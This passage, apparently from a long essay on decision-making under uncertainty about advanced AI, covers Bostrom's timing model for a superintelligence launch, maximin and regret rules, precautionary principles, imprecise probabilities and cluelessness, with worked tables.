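This holds when x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. The threshold is this high almost entirely because of the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years, raising the expected 40 to 60, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

The threshold is also sensitive to discounting, which means valuing a benefit less the later it comes. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the threshold falls from 97% to about 44% under Bostrom's formulas, because most of the 1,400 years are so far off that they count for very little.

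### When to launch

Besides launching advanced AI now or never, people could wait while researchers make it safer, but some of those alive today would die in the meantime. In Bostrom's second model, 2.5% of people die each year before the launch, while safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining AI risk.

Suppose the risk starts at 20% and safety work removes a tenth of what remains each year. The best wait is about eight months, by which time the risk has fallen to 18.6%. At that point, another year of work would remove about two percentage points of risk. But during that year about 2% of people would die who would otherwise have survived the launch, so waiting longer has no net benefit.

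For an initial risk p and a continuous rate of safety progress r, the best wait is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40, and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch immediately. The table shows some of Bostrom's results, first without discounting and then with a 3% discount rate.

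| Share of risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | now / now | now / now | now / 29.1 years | 14.3 / 75.8 years |
| 10% | now / now | 8.1 months / 2.6 years | 9.4 / 11.3 years | 13.8 / 15.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 / 7.5 months | 2.6 / 2.6 years | 3.9 / 3.9 years | 4.6 / 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 / 8.2 months | 1.3 / 1.3 years | 1.7 / 1.7 years | 1.9 / 1.9 years |

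Long waits are unnecessary when progress is fast, and often achieve too little when it is very slow. The longest waits are justified when risk is high and progress is slow. Discounting has a large effect in these cases. It favours waiting, because it reduces the value of the centuries that a successful launch would add much more than the value of the next few decades, which a failed launch would take away. But if life after the launch would also be much better than life today, discounting can favour an earlier date, because impatient people want the improvement sooner.

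Bostrom then argues that a pause is most useful late, once developers have a system that is ready to launch. His slogan for this policy is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". At that point safety researchers can test the system itself, rather than only its predecessors, and use its abilities to speed up their own work. In one scenario, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year for five years after that. The best pause is then 1.3 years if the initial risk is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80% or more.

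The recommended pauses end exactly when the assumed phases end, at 1.3 and 6.3 years, so they are only as reliable as the guess about how long the burst of safety progress will last. A late pause may also be hard to carry out. Bostrom notes that the leading developer is probably only a few months ahead, so a company that paused alone for 1.3 years could expect a rival to overtake it. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, for example by pushing development into secret military programmes.

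### Objections to the timing model

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only people alive now, so his model includes the roughly eight billion deaths extinction would cause but not the loss of later generations. In the paper's online discussion, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objects that the model leaves out much of what living people want, such as happy lives for their children and a world that does not end. Another commenter argues that "the choice of ethical framework of course trivially overdetermines the answer".

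Bostrom replies that this view addresses only one part of a larger moral question, and that working out what each part implies can be useful even for people who reject it. That is a fair defence of the exercise, but it means nobody can take a launch date straight from the tables.

One commenter tested how much the best wait before launch depends on ignoring future people. Suppose people alive today have a modest concern for later generations and would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. With an initial risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch drops from about 19% to about 6%.

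The same commenter challenged the 97% threshold by imagining a government that could kill 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% would live 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, which is more than 40, so the deal is worth taking under the simple model. Most people would find it monstrous, but it is arguably better than a 97% chance of killing everyone, because the survivors could have children and humanity would continue.

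In reply, Bostrom says the model showed only that launching would raise life expectancy at risks up to 97%, not that such a risk was acceptable. Killing a random group of people may also be morally different from allowing a technology to develop, and the deal would leave survivors and victims with extremely unequal lives. These are good reasons to treat the two cases differently, but a sum of expected life-years doesn't include any of them. Jones acknowledges a similar gap in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction. Many people think extinction is worse, and counting it that way would lower the acceptable risk.

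A further objection, that the model would postpone the launch forever, applies only if the safety work fails. If the work succeeds, people who rerun the model a year later start from a lower risk and get a shorter wait. With an initial risk of 50% that halves every year, the best wait is 3.9 years. A year later the risk is 25% and the best wait is 2.9 years, so the launch date stays the same.

The objection is stronger if the safety work fails. The risk would still be 50% after a year, and anyone just as hopeful about the next year's work would again get 3.9 years. Bostrom also describes two ways people might keep delaying without good reason. They might put off a frightening step each time it comes close, like a swimmer hesitating at the edge of cold water. Or the people in charge might always be healthy and middle-aged, with less to lose by waiting than the old and the sick.

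Age does not reliably predict what people want. In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the accelerationism in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances, even though at 58 he stands to gain more from an early launch than most people.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

An extremely unlikely outcome can dominate an expected value if it is good or bad enough. Suppose someone adds a state D to the running table, with a probability of one in a million, in which proceeding destroys a future worth a billion points. This lowers the expected value of proceeding by 1,000 points, which outweighs everything else in the table. An opponent could then add a state E, about as unlikely, in which halting forfeits an equally valuable future. The decision would now depend on which of the two probabilities was slightly larger, and nobody could estimate either one.

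*La Última Frontera de La Filosofía* (2025), a Spanish-language essay, sets out an expected-value argument for longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. If humanity survives, the number of future lives could be so vast that even a slight reduction in the risk of extinction would do an enormous amount of good. With 10²³ possible future people, cutting the risk by one part in a trillion would save 100 billion lives in expectation, more than twelve times the number of people alive today. One participant in the discussion of Bostrom's paper rejects this kind of reasoning because it makes everyone now living count for almost nothing by comparison.

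One response is to put a ceiling on utility, so that no prize or loss is large enough to dominate the calculation. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn showed that Savage's axioms imply such a ceiling. In Jones's models, utility has no ceiling when γ is 1, and infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction, a result Jones finds unappealing. When γ is 2, utility has a ceiling and the acceptable risk is only 7.1%. But this ceiling applies to each person's utility in each year, and the number of people and years can still grow without limit. If the future is not discounted and AI does not lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls to zero.

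Another response is to ignore any probability below some threshold, such as one in a million. But people can divide a risk into parts that each fall below the threshold. A thousand separate dangers, each with a probability just under one in a million, add up to a risk of almost one in a thousand, and someone following this rule would ignore the whole risk.

The problem is less serious for people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% or 10%, because those probabilities are not tiny. Jones's case for spending on safety assumes a 1% risk and counts only people alive now, so it does not depend on an astronomically large future. But someone who puts the risk at one in a million would have to base any expected-value case for halting AI on the vast number of people who might live later.

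## Guarding against the worst case: maximin, regret and the precautionary principle

People who cannot settle on a probability of catastrophe could use a decision rule that needs no probabilities. The simplest such rules depend only on how good or bad the outcomes are. Precautionary principles apply a similar idea to public policy, calling for protective steps against a serious threat before anyone has proved that it is real.

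### Three rules that need no probabilities

Maximin picks the act whose worst outcome is best. In the running table, the worst outcomes are 0 for Proceed, 5 for Slow and 30 for Halt, so maximin picks Halt. People who use it only have to rank the outcomes, not say how much better one is than another.

An act's regret in a given state is the gap between what it yields and what the best act for that state yields. In state A, for example, Halt yields 30 and Proceed, the best act, yields 100, so Halt's regret is 70. Minimax regret picks the act whose largest regret is smallest, which here is Slow.

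| Act | Regret in A | Regret in B | Regret in C | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 70 | 30 | 70 |
| Slow | 20 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Halt | 70 | 40 | 0 | 70 |

The Hurwicz rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, mixes each act's best and worst outcomes. The user chooses an optimism weight α between 0 and 1 and scores each act as α × best + (1 − α) × worst:

- Proceed: 100α
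- Slow: 80α + 5(1 − α) = 5 + 75α
- Halt: 30

Halt scores highest when α is below 0.3, and Proceed does when α is above 0.3. Slow never scores highest, because its good result in state B is neither its best nor its worst and so doesn't affect its score.

Three people who agree on every number in the table could therefore choose three different acts by using these rules. Each would then have to defend a rule that has awkward results. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* illustrates the usual complaint about maximin with a choice between an act that yields 7 or 6 and one that yields 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

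People also disagree about which rule is more cautious. In an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, a lake seems to be dying, and officials can add iron acetate or do nothing. Some scientists think the treatment will save the lake, others that the lake will recover anyway, and others that it will die anyway. The lake's death counts as −12 and the treatment's harm to land animals as −5. The worst outcome is −17 with treatment and −12 without it, so doing nothing is the maximin choice. But the largest regret is 5 for treating the lake and 7 for doing nothing, so treatment is the minimax regret choice. Hansson thinks maximin gives the precautionary answer, while Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits.

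### How the rows and columns affect the choice

If column C is deleted, the worst outcomes become 0, 70 and 30, and maximin switches from Halt to Slow. The Hurwicz rule also picks Slow unless α is above about 0.78. Minimax regret picks Slow with or without the column.

Adding a column can have the same effect. Suppose a state D contains a deadly new disease that only advanced AI could stop in time, with outcomes of 90 for Proceed, 60 for Slow and 0 for Halt. Halt's worst outcome is now 0 and Slow's is still 5, so maximin picks Slow, however unlikely the disease is. Because maximin counts a far-fetched state as much as a likely one, people who want a particular answer have a strong reason to argue about which states are listed.

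Minimax regret also depends on which acts are listed in the rows. If Slow is unavailable, perhaps because rival companies would never agree to it, the best outcome in both B and C is 30. Proceed then has a largest regret of 30 and Halt one of 70, so the rule selects Proceed. Adding Slow raises Proceed's largest regret to 70, equal to Halt's. If Slow had scored 75 in state B instead of 70, Halt would even rank above Proceed, although the outcomes of both acts would be the same as before. Anyone who uses this rule must therefore list only acts that people could really carry out.

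Dominitz and Manski propose giving each state a "degree of membership" between 0 and 1, which measures how fully it belongs in the table. Unlike probabilities, these degrees do not have to add up to one. In the running table, giving state C a degree of 0.5 would halve the regrets in that column, and a degree of 0 would remove them.

The same weighting works badly with maximin. Everyone has ruled out the state in column C, so its outcomes are multiplied by 0. They all become 0, which is also the score for catastrophe. All three acts then have a worst outcome of 0, and maximin can't choose between them. Dominitz and Manski find that weighted maximin often violates their reasonable requirements for a rule, while weighted minimax regret always meets them.

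Another response is to treat every listed state as equally likely and use expected value. With a third each for A, B and C, Slow scores about 52, Proceed 33 and Halt 30. But the ranking also depends on how the states are divided. If someone split state A into five varieties, A would get five-sevenths of the probability, and Proceed would beat Slow by 71 to 68. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *‘We simply do not know’*, calls the equal-chances assumption essentially arbitrary, because people who know nothing about the probabilities have no reason to think them equal.

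### A family of precautionary principles

The precautionary principle emerged in West Germany in the 1970s as a response to acid rain and other environmental problems. More than twenty definitions now exist. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, distinguishes three levels of strictness:

- The weak version, from the Rio Declaration of 1992, says that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection.
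- The strong version, from a 1998 conference at Wingspread in Wisconsin, calls for precautions against threats to health or the environment and places the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity. It doesn't mention costs.
- The super-strong version forbids the activity until science shows that the damage "will not occur".

The super-strong version of the precautionary principle requires a higher standard of proof than a criminal court, where proof beyond reasonable doubt corresponds to a probability of guilt above 99% but below 100%. No AI developer could meet this higher standard, so for advanced AI this version amounts to a permanent Halt.

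These principles also differ in function. Some, such as maximin, are decision rules. Peterson, a philosopher who later argued that the precautionary principle is incoherent, proposed one that only removes options, ruling out any act that could lead to an outcome below some cutoff. With a cutoff of 3 in the running table, this removes Proceed and leaves the choice between Slow and Halt to another rule. A cutoff of 10 also removes Slow.

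Other versions of the precautionary principle specify who bears the burden of proof. Companies that may build until someone proves a danger have some reason not to look for one, whereas requiring them to show first that a system is safe gives them a reason to test it. The proof need not be absolute. Some authors would split the burden, requiring a regulator to offer some evidence of serious harm and the company to supply information about its product.

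A third group consists of procedures. Wingspread calls for an open and democratic process that includes the people affected and examines every alternative, including doing nothing. Such procedures may improve a decision, but people who follow them still need another way to choose an act.

Many versions of the precautionary principle share a three-part structure that the philosopher Daniel Steel calls a tripod. They call for a stated remedy when a threat meets a damage condition and the evidence for it meets a knowledge condition. "Take precautions against AI" leaves all three parts unspecified. A usable version might prohibit a developer from releasing an AI system if independent testers have shown that it can help someone kill a million people.

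Steel also requires proportionality, which has two parts. Consistency means that the principle must not recommend against its own remedy. Efficiency means choosing the remedy that gives up the least among those that pass the consistency test. To build a version of the principle, people choose a safety target and define damage as missing it. They then choose the least demanding standard of evidence that still gives consistent advice. If both Slow and Halt met the target, efficiency would favour Slow in states A and B, where it gives up less. But if the target is to avoid catastrophe and state C meets the knowledge condition, Slow misses the target and only Halt is left.

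### When worst-case reasoning is reasonable

Few defenders of maximin recommend it for everyday choices. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, building on John Rawls, would use it only when four conditions hold:

- People have no reliable information about the probabilities.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The acts that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
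- All the outcomes considered are realistic.

Gardiner illustrates the idea with a choice between option A, which leads to either winning $100 or being shot, and option B, which leads to either winning $50 or getting a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the odds should take B, because an extra $50 is not worth the risk of being shot.

The second condition is the hardest to meet for AI. Sunstein discusses a "Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle", which would use maximin to justify elaborate measures against potentially horrific risks whose probabilities nobody can assign. Another version, for irreversible harm, accepts some loss now to gain time to learn. He objects that the maximin argument is trivial where precaution means giving up almost nothing and hard to apply where it means giving up a lot. Eliminating AI's worst case would also mean losing "extraordinary gains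 in terms of money, health, safety and more".

In the running table, choosing Halt gives up 70 points if state A is true, so the second condition clearly fails. It might hold for someone who rates Halt at 95, but that person doesn't need maximin, since Halt would have by far the highest expected value even with equal chances for the three states. The philosopher Greg Bognar makes this objection to Gardiner's principle in general, arguing that in the cases it covers, using expected value with equal probabilities leads to the same choices. Defenders reply that assigning equal probabilities gives people a false sense of control over a situation they don't understand. That is a fair point about how to justify the choice, but Halt would still be chosen in this case.

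Some decisions under uncertainty need neither maximin nor a precise probability. Sunstein gives the example of a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits between $150 million and $5 billion. It is worth adopting because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. This method, called breakeven analysis, fails when a technology's costs and benefits could each be anything from zero to $900 billion or more. Advanced AI looks more like this case than like the regulation.

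### Precaution or cost-benefit analysis for AI

Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, argues that AI is a prime case for maximin. The argument has three steps:

1. Precaution may be justified when a new technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe and its effects are uncertain.
2. AI's future is uncertain, and many experts see a substantial chance of disaster.
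3. Governments should therefore choose the policy with the best worst case, instead of waiting until someone can measure the risk.

Tokson was replying to the newsletter AI Snake Oil, whose writers thought estimates of extinction risk were too unreliable to guide policy. Tokson points out that governments already regulate climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact figures. Tokson also thinks people can roughly estimate the AI risk by splitting it into parts and looking for precedents. One precedent is that other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate since humans came to dominate the planet.

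These two lines of argument are in tension, because better estimates weaken the case for a rule that ignores probabilities. Tokson's policy example is also much milder than maximin. Tokson calls SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have set basic safety requirements for AI developers, a small step in the right direction. Such requirements may make a catastrophe less likely, but if one could still happen, the worst case is unchanged, and maximin provides no reason to favour the bill because it ignores the reduction in probability.

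Phillips-Robins (2022) argues the opposite in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, a paper for the Institute for Law & AI. The paper proposes that US agencies use numerical cost-benefit analysis even for threats to human survival. It argues that any choice policymakers make is an implicit bet about the probabilities, so they should state the bet and try to improve it.

Phillips-Robins also argues that maximin is too cautious. Suppose trials show that a heart drug is safe and will probably save thousands of lives, but experts see a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a serious long-term problem that would affect millions. Maximin would reject the drug. A defender could say that the rule applies only to threats above some level of plausibility, but setting that level requires a rough probability. Maximin also gives no guidance on which precautions to take, or how much to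 spend on them, when no policy removes the worst case, as with a pandemic.

The claim about implicit bets is weaker than it sounds because, as the running table showed, people with very different credences can all find that Slow has the highest expected value. We can therefore infer only that a minister who chooses Slow has a credence somewhere in a wide range, and the choice gives no reason to think that credence is well founded. Phillips-Robins does show that policymakers need some view about likelihood, however rough, to choose between precautions that reduce a risk without removing it.

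Cost-benefit analysis also has trouble with catastrophes, as Phillips-Robins acknowledges. The UN's climate panel gave a 90% chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by two to five degrees, which leaves about a 5% chance of more than five. Nobody knows how quickly the chances fall for warming beyond that. If they fall quickly, as they do for extremes in people's heights, there is little chance of more than about six degrees. If they fall slowly, giving the distribution a "fat tail", there is more than a 1% chance of over ten degrees.

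The economist Martin Weitzman showed that, under some common assumptions, a fat enough tail makes the expected loss infinite, which implies that society should spend almost everything it has on prevention. Analysts can avoid this result by capping the loss they assign to extinction, but the answer then depends heavily on the cap they choose. Phillips-Robins therefore wants agencies to start with the numbers and also explain in words why the policy makes sense.

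Kaivanto tries to reconcile precaution with its main rival, the innovation principle, under which regulators consider how much innovation a rule would prevent. Under its strictest form, they allow new technology by default and deal with problems later. Kaivanto argues that the weak forms of both principles lead to the same calculation. A regulator can make two mistakes, blocking a safe technology or approving a dangerous one. If the expected loss from a mistaken block is small compared with that from a mistaken approval, the regulator should block. If it is comparatively large, the regulator should approve. In between, the best policy is to wait and monitor, for example by allowing a limited trial under supervision.

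The size of the middle range depends on how well scientific evidence distinguishes dangerous technology from safe technology. If people do not trust the science at all, the range disappears, and each group demands a ban or an approval according to its own view of the costs. The model shows why two sides can become polarised, but an expected cost depends partly on how likely the mistake is, and the optimist and the pessimist would still put different numbers into the model.

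### When every option could be catastrophic

Cass Sunstein has argued that a very demanding precautionary principle forbids everything. If regulators must act against any possible risk, they must also act against the risks that regulation creates. AI might destroy humanity, but it might also find a cure for a disease that would otherwise kill millions, so the principle would forbid both building AI and refusing to build it.

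Most versions of the precautionary principle avoid this result by applying only to more severe damage. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* examines a proposed treaty that would ban work towards superintelligence and lists what could go wrong with each choice. Refusing to sign and continuing to build could lead to human extinction. Halting could mean losing economic, military, scientific and medical benefits, and a country that halted might fall behind others that did not. A principle that applies only to extinction would favour the treaty, because the paper lists extinction only as a risk of refusing to sign.

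A precautionary principle with a lower threshold, such as a million deaths, could count against halting advanced AI as well as developing it. About 62 million people die every year. If advanced AI would prevent even a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean about six million more deaths.

Someone could also argue that halting might lead to extinction, for example by leaving people without the technology to stop an engineered virus. The damage condition then can't separate the options. Steel's method raises the standard of evidence until only one of the two threats meets it. This lets the principle avoid paralysis, but people then have to judge which threat has better evidence. Those who believe in state A and those who believe in state C will probably disagree about that too.

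### Peterson's inconsistency results

Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that precautionary decision rules conflict with other principles that almost everyone accepts. His first result concerns a rule with two parts. If one act is more likely than another to end in catastrophe, reject it, and if both are equally likely to, accept either. The contradiction takes four steps:

1. Take two catastrophes, one that kills a tenth of humanity and a worse one that kills everyone.
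2. Act X has a 6% chance of the first and a 4% chance of the second. Act Y has these chances the other way round. Otherwise both lead to the same ordinary future.
3. Both acts have a 10% chance of catastrophe, so the precautionary rule says that either is acceptable.
4. X is the same as Y except that the worse catastrophe is less likely, so only X should be acceptable.

A defender can avoid this problem by dropping the second part of the rule and considering how bad each catastrophe is. Peterson's second result uses a weaker rule without that part. The weaker rule requires rejecting an act if it is sufficiently more likely than another to cause an equally bad catastrophe, provided neither chance is negligible.

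Suppose one act has a 1% chance of extinction, a 98% chance of an ordinary future and a 1% chance of a splendid one. Another has a 3% chance of extinction, a 1% chance of an ordinary future and a 96% chance of a splendid one. If the rise from 1% to 3% is large enough to trigger the rule, the rule rejects the second act. This is inconsistent with the view that benefits can sometimes make up for such an increase, because anyone who holds that view must accept the second act in at least one case of this kind.

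Critics objected that Peterson assumed people can rank every pair of acts and compare the likelihood of any two outcomes, whereas the precautionary principle is meant for situations where they can't. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2024) shows that the contradictions remain without those assumptions. In Stewart's version, people only have to say which acts they find acceptable in a given choice. They might accept two acts because the acts are equally good, or because they can't compare them. They also only need to compare the likelihood of the few events that appear in the proof.

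So deep uncertainty alone is not enough to defend these rules. The results do not determine which principle to give up. A strict defender of precaution could refuse any large enough increase in the risk of catastrophe, whatever the benefits, but would then have to refuse the 96% chance of a splendid future in the example, however splendid it was.

Stewart suggests combining expected-value and worst-case reasoning when people can't settle on one set of probabilities. They first keep every act that has the highest expected value under at least one set they consider reasonable. From those, they choose the act whose lowest expected value across all the reasonable sets is highest.

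For example, each act in the running table came first under one of the three sets of credences used earlier, so all three acts survive the first step. Their lowest expected values are 10 for Proceed, 19 for Slow and 30 for Halt, so the second step picks Halt. If people decide that the set giving state C an 80% chance is too pessimistic and rule it out, Halt no longer comes first under any remaining set and drops out. The lowest expected values are then 50 for Proceed and 62 for Slow, so the rule picks Slow.

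The philosopher Paul Bartha and colleagues reverse the order, avoiding catastrophe first and comparing expected values afterwards. If outcomes of 5 or less count as catastrophes, their order leads to Halt even when state C has a probability of only 5%. Stewart's order seems easier to defend to an optimist, because the chosen act must be best under at least one reasonable view of the probabilities. But the parties must still agree on which views are reasonable.

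### Limits on the price of precaution

Even people who agree that precaution is right need to know when to stop studying a risk and make a decision. *The Black Hole Challenge* (Munthe, 2019) describes why this is hard for existential risks, which threaten everything of value. Regulators study an ordinary risk, such as a new pesticide, until making a decision matters more than gaining further certainty. The possible harm from an existential risk is so large that more research always seems worthwhile, so each such risk could absorb all the money and effort people have.

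Steel's efficiency requirement does not solve this, since it is about reaching a given level of safety at the lowest cost, not about which level to choose. Munthe compares the problem to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should practise religion because even a small chance of eternal punishment outweighs anything they would give up in this life. He says that anyone who wants to spend heavily on remote threats to humanity should explain why they don't also go to church.

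Haggstrom, the critic of Bostrom's timing paper, replied to an earlier version of this argument that existential risks have better evidence behind them than religious threats do. Munthe answers that this leaves the problem unsolved, because people can't say how much evidence a threat needs before it deserves attention unless they already know how much effort to put into investigating it. Haggstrom also said he wanted only a moderate amount of research, and Munthe asks what could justify stopping there if the stakes are as high as Haggstrom says.

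The problem is less severe for people who put a finite value on survival. Jones's calculation of how much to spend on AI safety produced a definite figure because it assigned each life a monetary value and included diminishing returns to spending. Someone who rejects that kind of calculation needs another way to set a limit, and Munthe suggests two.

The first is to look for an option that is "good enough". Ten options might range from using a technology at once to never using it, with more and more research in between. If the sixth is good enough, the earlier ones are irresponsible and the later ones require too much sacrifice. The standard has to be absolute, because if people judged each option only against the stakes, an existential threat would make every option with a tolerable sacrifice look inadequate. Munthe admits that nobody has worked out what the standard should be, but he suggests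 that guarding against a meteorite would not justify closing public services or giving up clean drinking water.

The second suggestion is to set end points and exit points before the work begins. People are reluctant to start a vast project with no end, and once they start one, they tend to find reasons to continue. A fixed limit helps with both problems. The limit can be somewhat arbitrary, since its purpose is to make a sensible amount of precaution possible. Munthe considers this suggestion slightly more promising than the first. For AI, a government might halt development for three years and publish in advance which test results would end the halt early. If the three years ended without clear results, the government would have to either lift the halt while state C was still possible or break its own limit.

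## Using ranges of probability and allowing for the unforeseen

The expected-value rule requires an exact probability for each state, while maximin uses no probabilities. Most people who think about advanced AI have some evidence about how likely each state is, but not enough to settle on exact probabilities. They could instead keep every set of probabilities that their evidence allows, an approach known as imprecise probability. This avoids false precision, but if the range is wide enough, it may not rule out any act. Allowing for outcomes that nobody has thought of widens the range further.

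### Why keep more than one distribution

A distribution assigns a credence to every state, such as 0.90 to state A, 0.05 to B and 0.05 to C. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for using a set of distributions when evidence is limited.

One reason to use ranges of probability is that any single distribution would be arbitrary. Someone who gives state C a 20% chance can rarely explain why they did not choose 15% or 30%. In 1854, the mathematician George Boole similarly called it "unphilosophical" to suppose that a number could measure the strength of an expectation.

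The other reason is that a set of distributions can show how much evidence a person has. Suppose one coin has landed heads in half of 10,000 tosses, and another is visibly bent but nobody has tossed it. Many people would give heads a 50% chance in both cases, although they have good evidence only for the first coin. With a set, their credence in heads might run from 49% to 51% for the first coin and from 20% to 80% for the second. Kollin and colleagues suggest including every distribution that is compatible with the evidence, though they concede that "compatible" is hard to define.

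People could try to get back to a single answer by averaging the three distributions used earlier, (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) and (0.10, 0.10, 0.80). With equal weights, Slow has a higher expected value than Proceed, 52 to 50. If the optimistic distribution gets half the weight and the others a quarter each, Proceed has the higher expected value, 60 to 58. The choice therefore depends on the weights, which are as hard to justify as the credences were.

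### Three rules for a set of distributions

Three common rules turn a set of distributions into a choice:

- Maximin expected value: find each act's lowest expected value across the set, and pick the act whose lowest value is highest.
- E-admissibility: permit any act that has the highest expected value under at least one distribution.
- Maximality: forbid an act only if some other act has a higher expected value under every distribution.

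If the set contains only one distribution, all three rules give the same answer as ordinary expected value. If it contains every possible distribution, the first rule becomes ordinary maximin, because an act's lowest expected value is then the value of its worst outcome.

The table below applies the rules to the three distributions, and then to the same set without the middle one.

| Rule | All three distributions | Without (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) |
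|---|---|---|
| Maximin expected value | Halt | Halt |
| E-admissibility | Proceed, Slow or Halt | Proceed or Halt |
| Maximality | Proceed, Slow or Halt | Proceed, Slow or Halt |

Stewart's method combined two of these rules, applying E-admissibility and then maximin expected value. When each rule is used alone on all three distributions, maximin expected value still selects Halt, but E-admissibility permits every act. Maximality also permits every act, because no act has a higher expected value than another under all three distributions. For example, Slow has a higher expected value than Halt under the first two distributions but a lower one under the third.

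Without the middle distribution, Slow ranks second under both remaining distributions, behind Proceed under the optimistic one and behind Halt under the pessimistic one. E-admissibility therefore rules it out, although many people would see it as the natural compromise. Maximality still permits it, because neither Proceed nor Halt beats it under both distributions. Slow becomes E-admissible again if the set includes distributions between the two extremes. For example, under a mixture of 30% optimistic and 70% pessimistic, Slow has an expected value of 36, against 34 for Proceed and 30 for Halt.

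Maximin expected value gives a definite answer, but here the most pessimistic distribution determines it. If A and B were equally likely under that distribution, the rule would switch to Slow once the probability of C fell below about 64%. People who want a halt therefore have a reason to insist that an 80% probability for C is reasonable, and their opponents have a reason to call it absurd.

The other two rules reflect the minister's ignorance more accurately, but they permit all three options in the running table. They can give guidance when the range of probabilities is narrower. Without the pessimistic distribution, for example, both rule out Halt.

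Philosophers call two acts incomparable when neither is better under every distribution and they are not equal under every distribution. This differs from a tie. If Slow and Halt were tied, raising Slow's score by one point in every state would make Slow the better choice. But here Slow's score under the pessimistic distribution would rise only from 19 to 20, while Halt scores 30, so the two would still be incomparable. A minister who finds this unhelpful might stop looking for the best act and seek one that does acceptably well under every distribution, an approach called robust satisficing.

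### Cluelessness about distant effects

Real acts have effects that spread for centuries, and the running table reduces them all to a single score. Philosophers use "cluelessness" to mean being unable to tell whether an act's total effects are better or worse than those of the alternative. It is mainly a problem for consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes alone.

The philosopher James Lenman described the problem in 2000. In his example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman who turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Many ordinary acts affect who meets whom, and therefore who is born, so a small kindness could eventually lead to a tyrant or prevent one.

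Hilary Greaves, another philosopher, distinguished simple cases from complex ones in 2016. In a simple case, such as helping someone across a road, people have no more reason to expect a distant disaster from helping than from walking past, so they can reasonably treat the unforeseeable effects as cancelling out. In a complex case, they have some reasons to expect one act to have systematically better distant effects than another, other reasons to expect worse ones, and no clear way to weigh them. Slowing AI development looks like a complex case, since it could give safety researchers more time or push the work into secret military programmes.

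Kollin and colleagues put made-up numbers on an example by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen. A donor can pay for mosquito nets that save a child from malaria, which scores 10 points, or grant a wish to a critically ill child, which scores 1 point. Saving lives may also increase the population, which could speed up technological progress or use up natural resources. The outcome for future generations scores −100 if resources run out and 50 if they don't. The chance that resources run out is 30% if the donor grants the wish, and somewhere between 30% and 80% if the donor pays for nets.

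Granting the wish has an expected value of 1 − 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 50 = 6. The expected value of the nets is 15 if the chance of depletion is 30%, but −60 if it is 80%. The nets are better only if that chance is below 36%. Maximality therefore permits either gift, although the nets do ten times as much for the children.

### DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness

Anthony DiGiovanni, one of Kollin's co-authors, set out a more sweeping argument in a series of essays in 2025. It concerns impartial altruism, the aim of doing the most good for everyone affected, however distant in space or time. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, restates the argument as three premises:

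- Normative: to justify preferring one act to another on impartial altruistic grounds, people need an argument that its total consequences are better in expectation. They must have grounds to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up every possible consequence, would rank it higher. It isn't enough that the act seems good by some rule of thumb.
- Conceptual: if people's understanding of the consequences is too coarse, they have no argument for expecting their idealised selves to rank either act higher, or to rank the two equally. The acts are then incomparable.
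- Empirical: people's understanding of total consequences really is that coarse, for any pair of acts.

It follows that nobody has an impartial altruistic justification for preferring any act to any other, even when choosing between working on AI safety and doing nothing about it.

The argument depends heavily on its empirical premise. A phrase such as "AI takes over" covers many possible worlds, some far better than others, and there are other outcomes that nobody has described. People are more likely to notice possibilities that interest them, so they cannot assume that the undescribed outcomes resemble the ones they know about. New discoveries have also reversed earlier judgements. For example, warning the public about dangerous AI once looked clearly good, but the warnings may have encouraged some people to found AI companies.

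The 2025 essays include a worked example about AI control, which is research on keeping AI systems in check even if they have harmful aims. The example divides the long-run future into four outcomes. It calculates the research's net effect by multiplying the change in each outcome's probability by that outcome's value and adding the results. DiGiovanni calls the inputs "wild guesses". The table shows two versions, which differ only in the value of a future controlled by benevolent humans.

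| Outcome | Change in probability | Value in version 1 | Value in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI controls the future | −0.020 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Benevolent humans control it | +0.010 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent humans control it | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.009 | 0 | 0 |
| Net effect of the research | | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |

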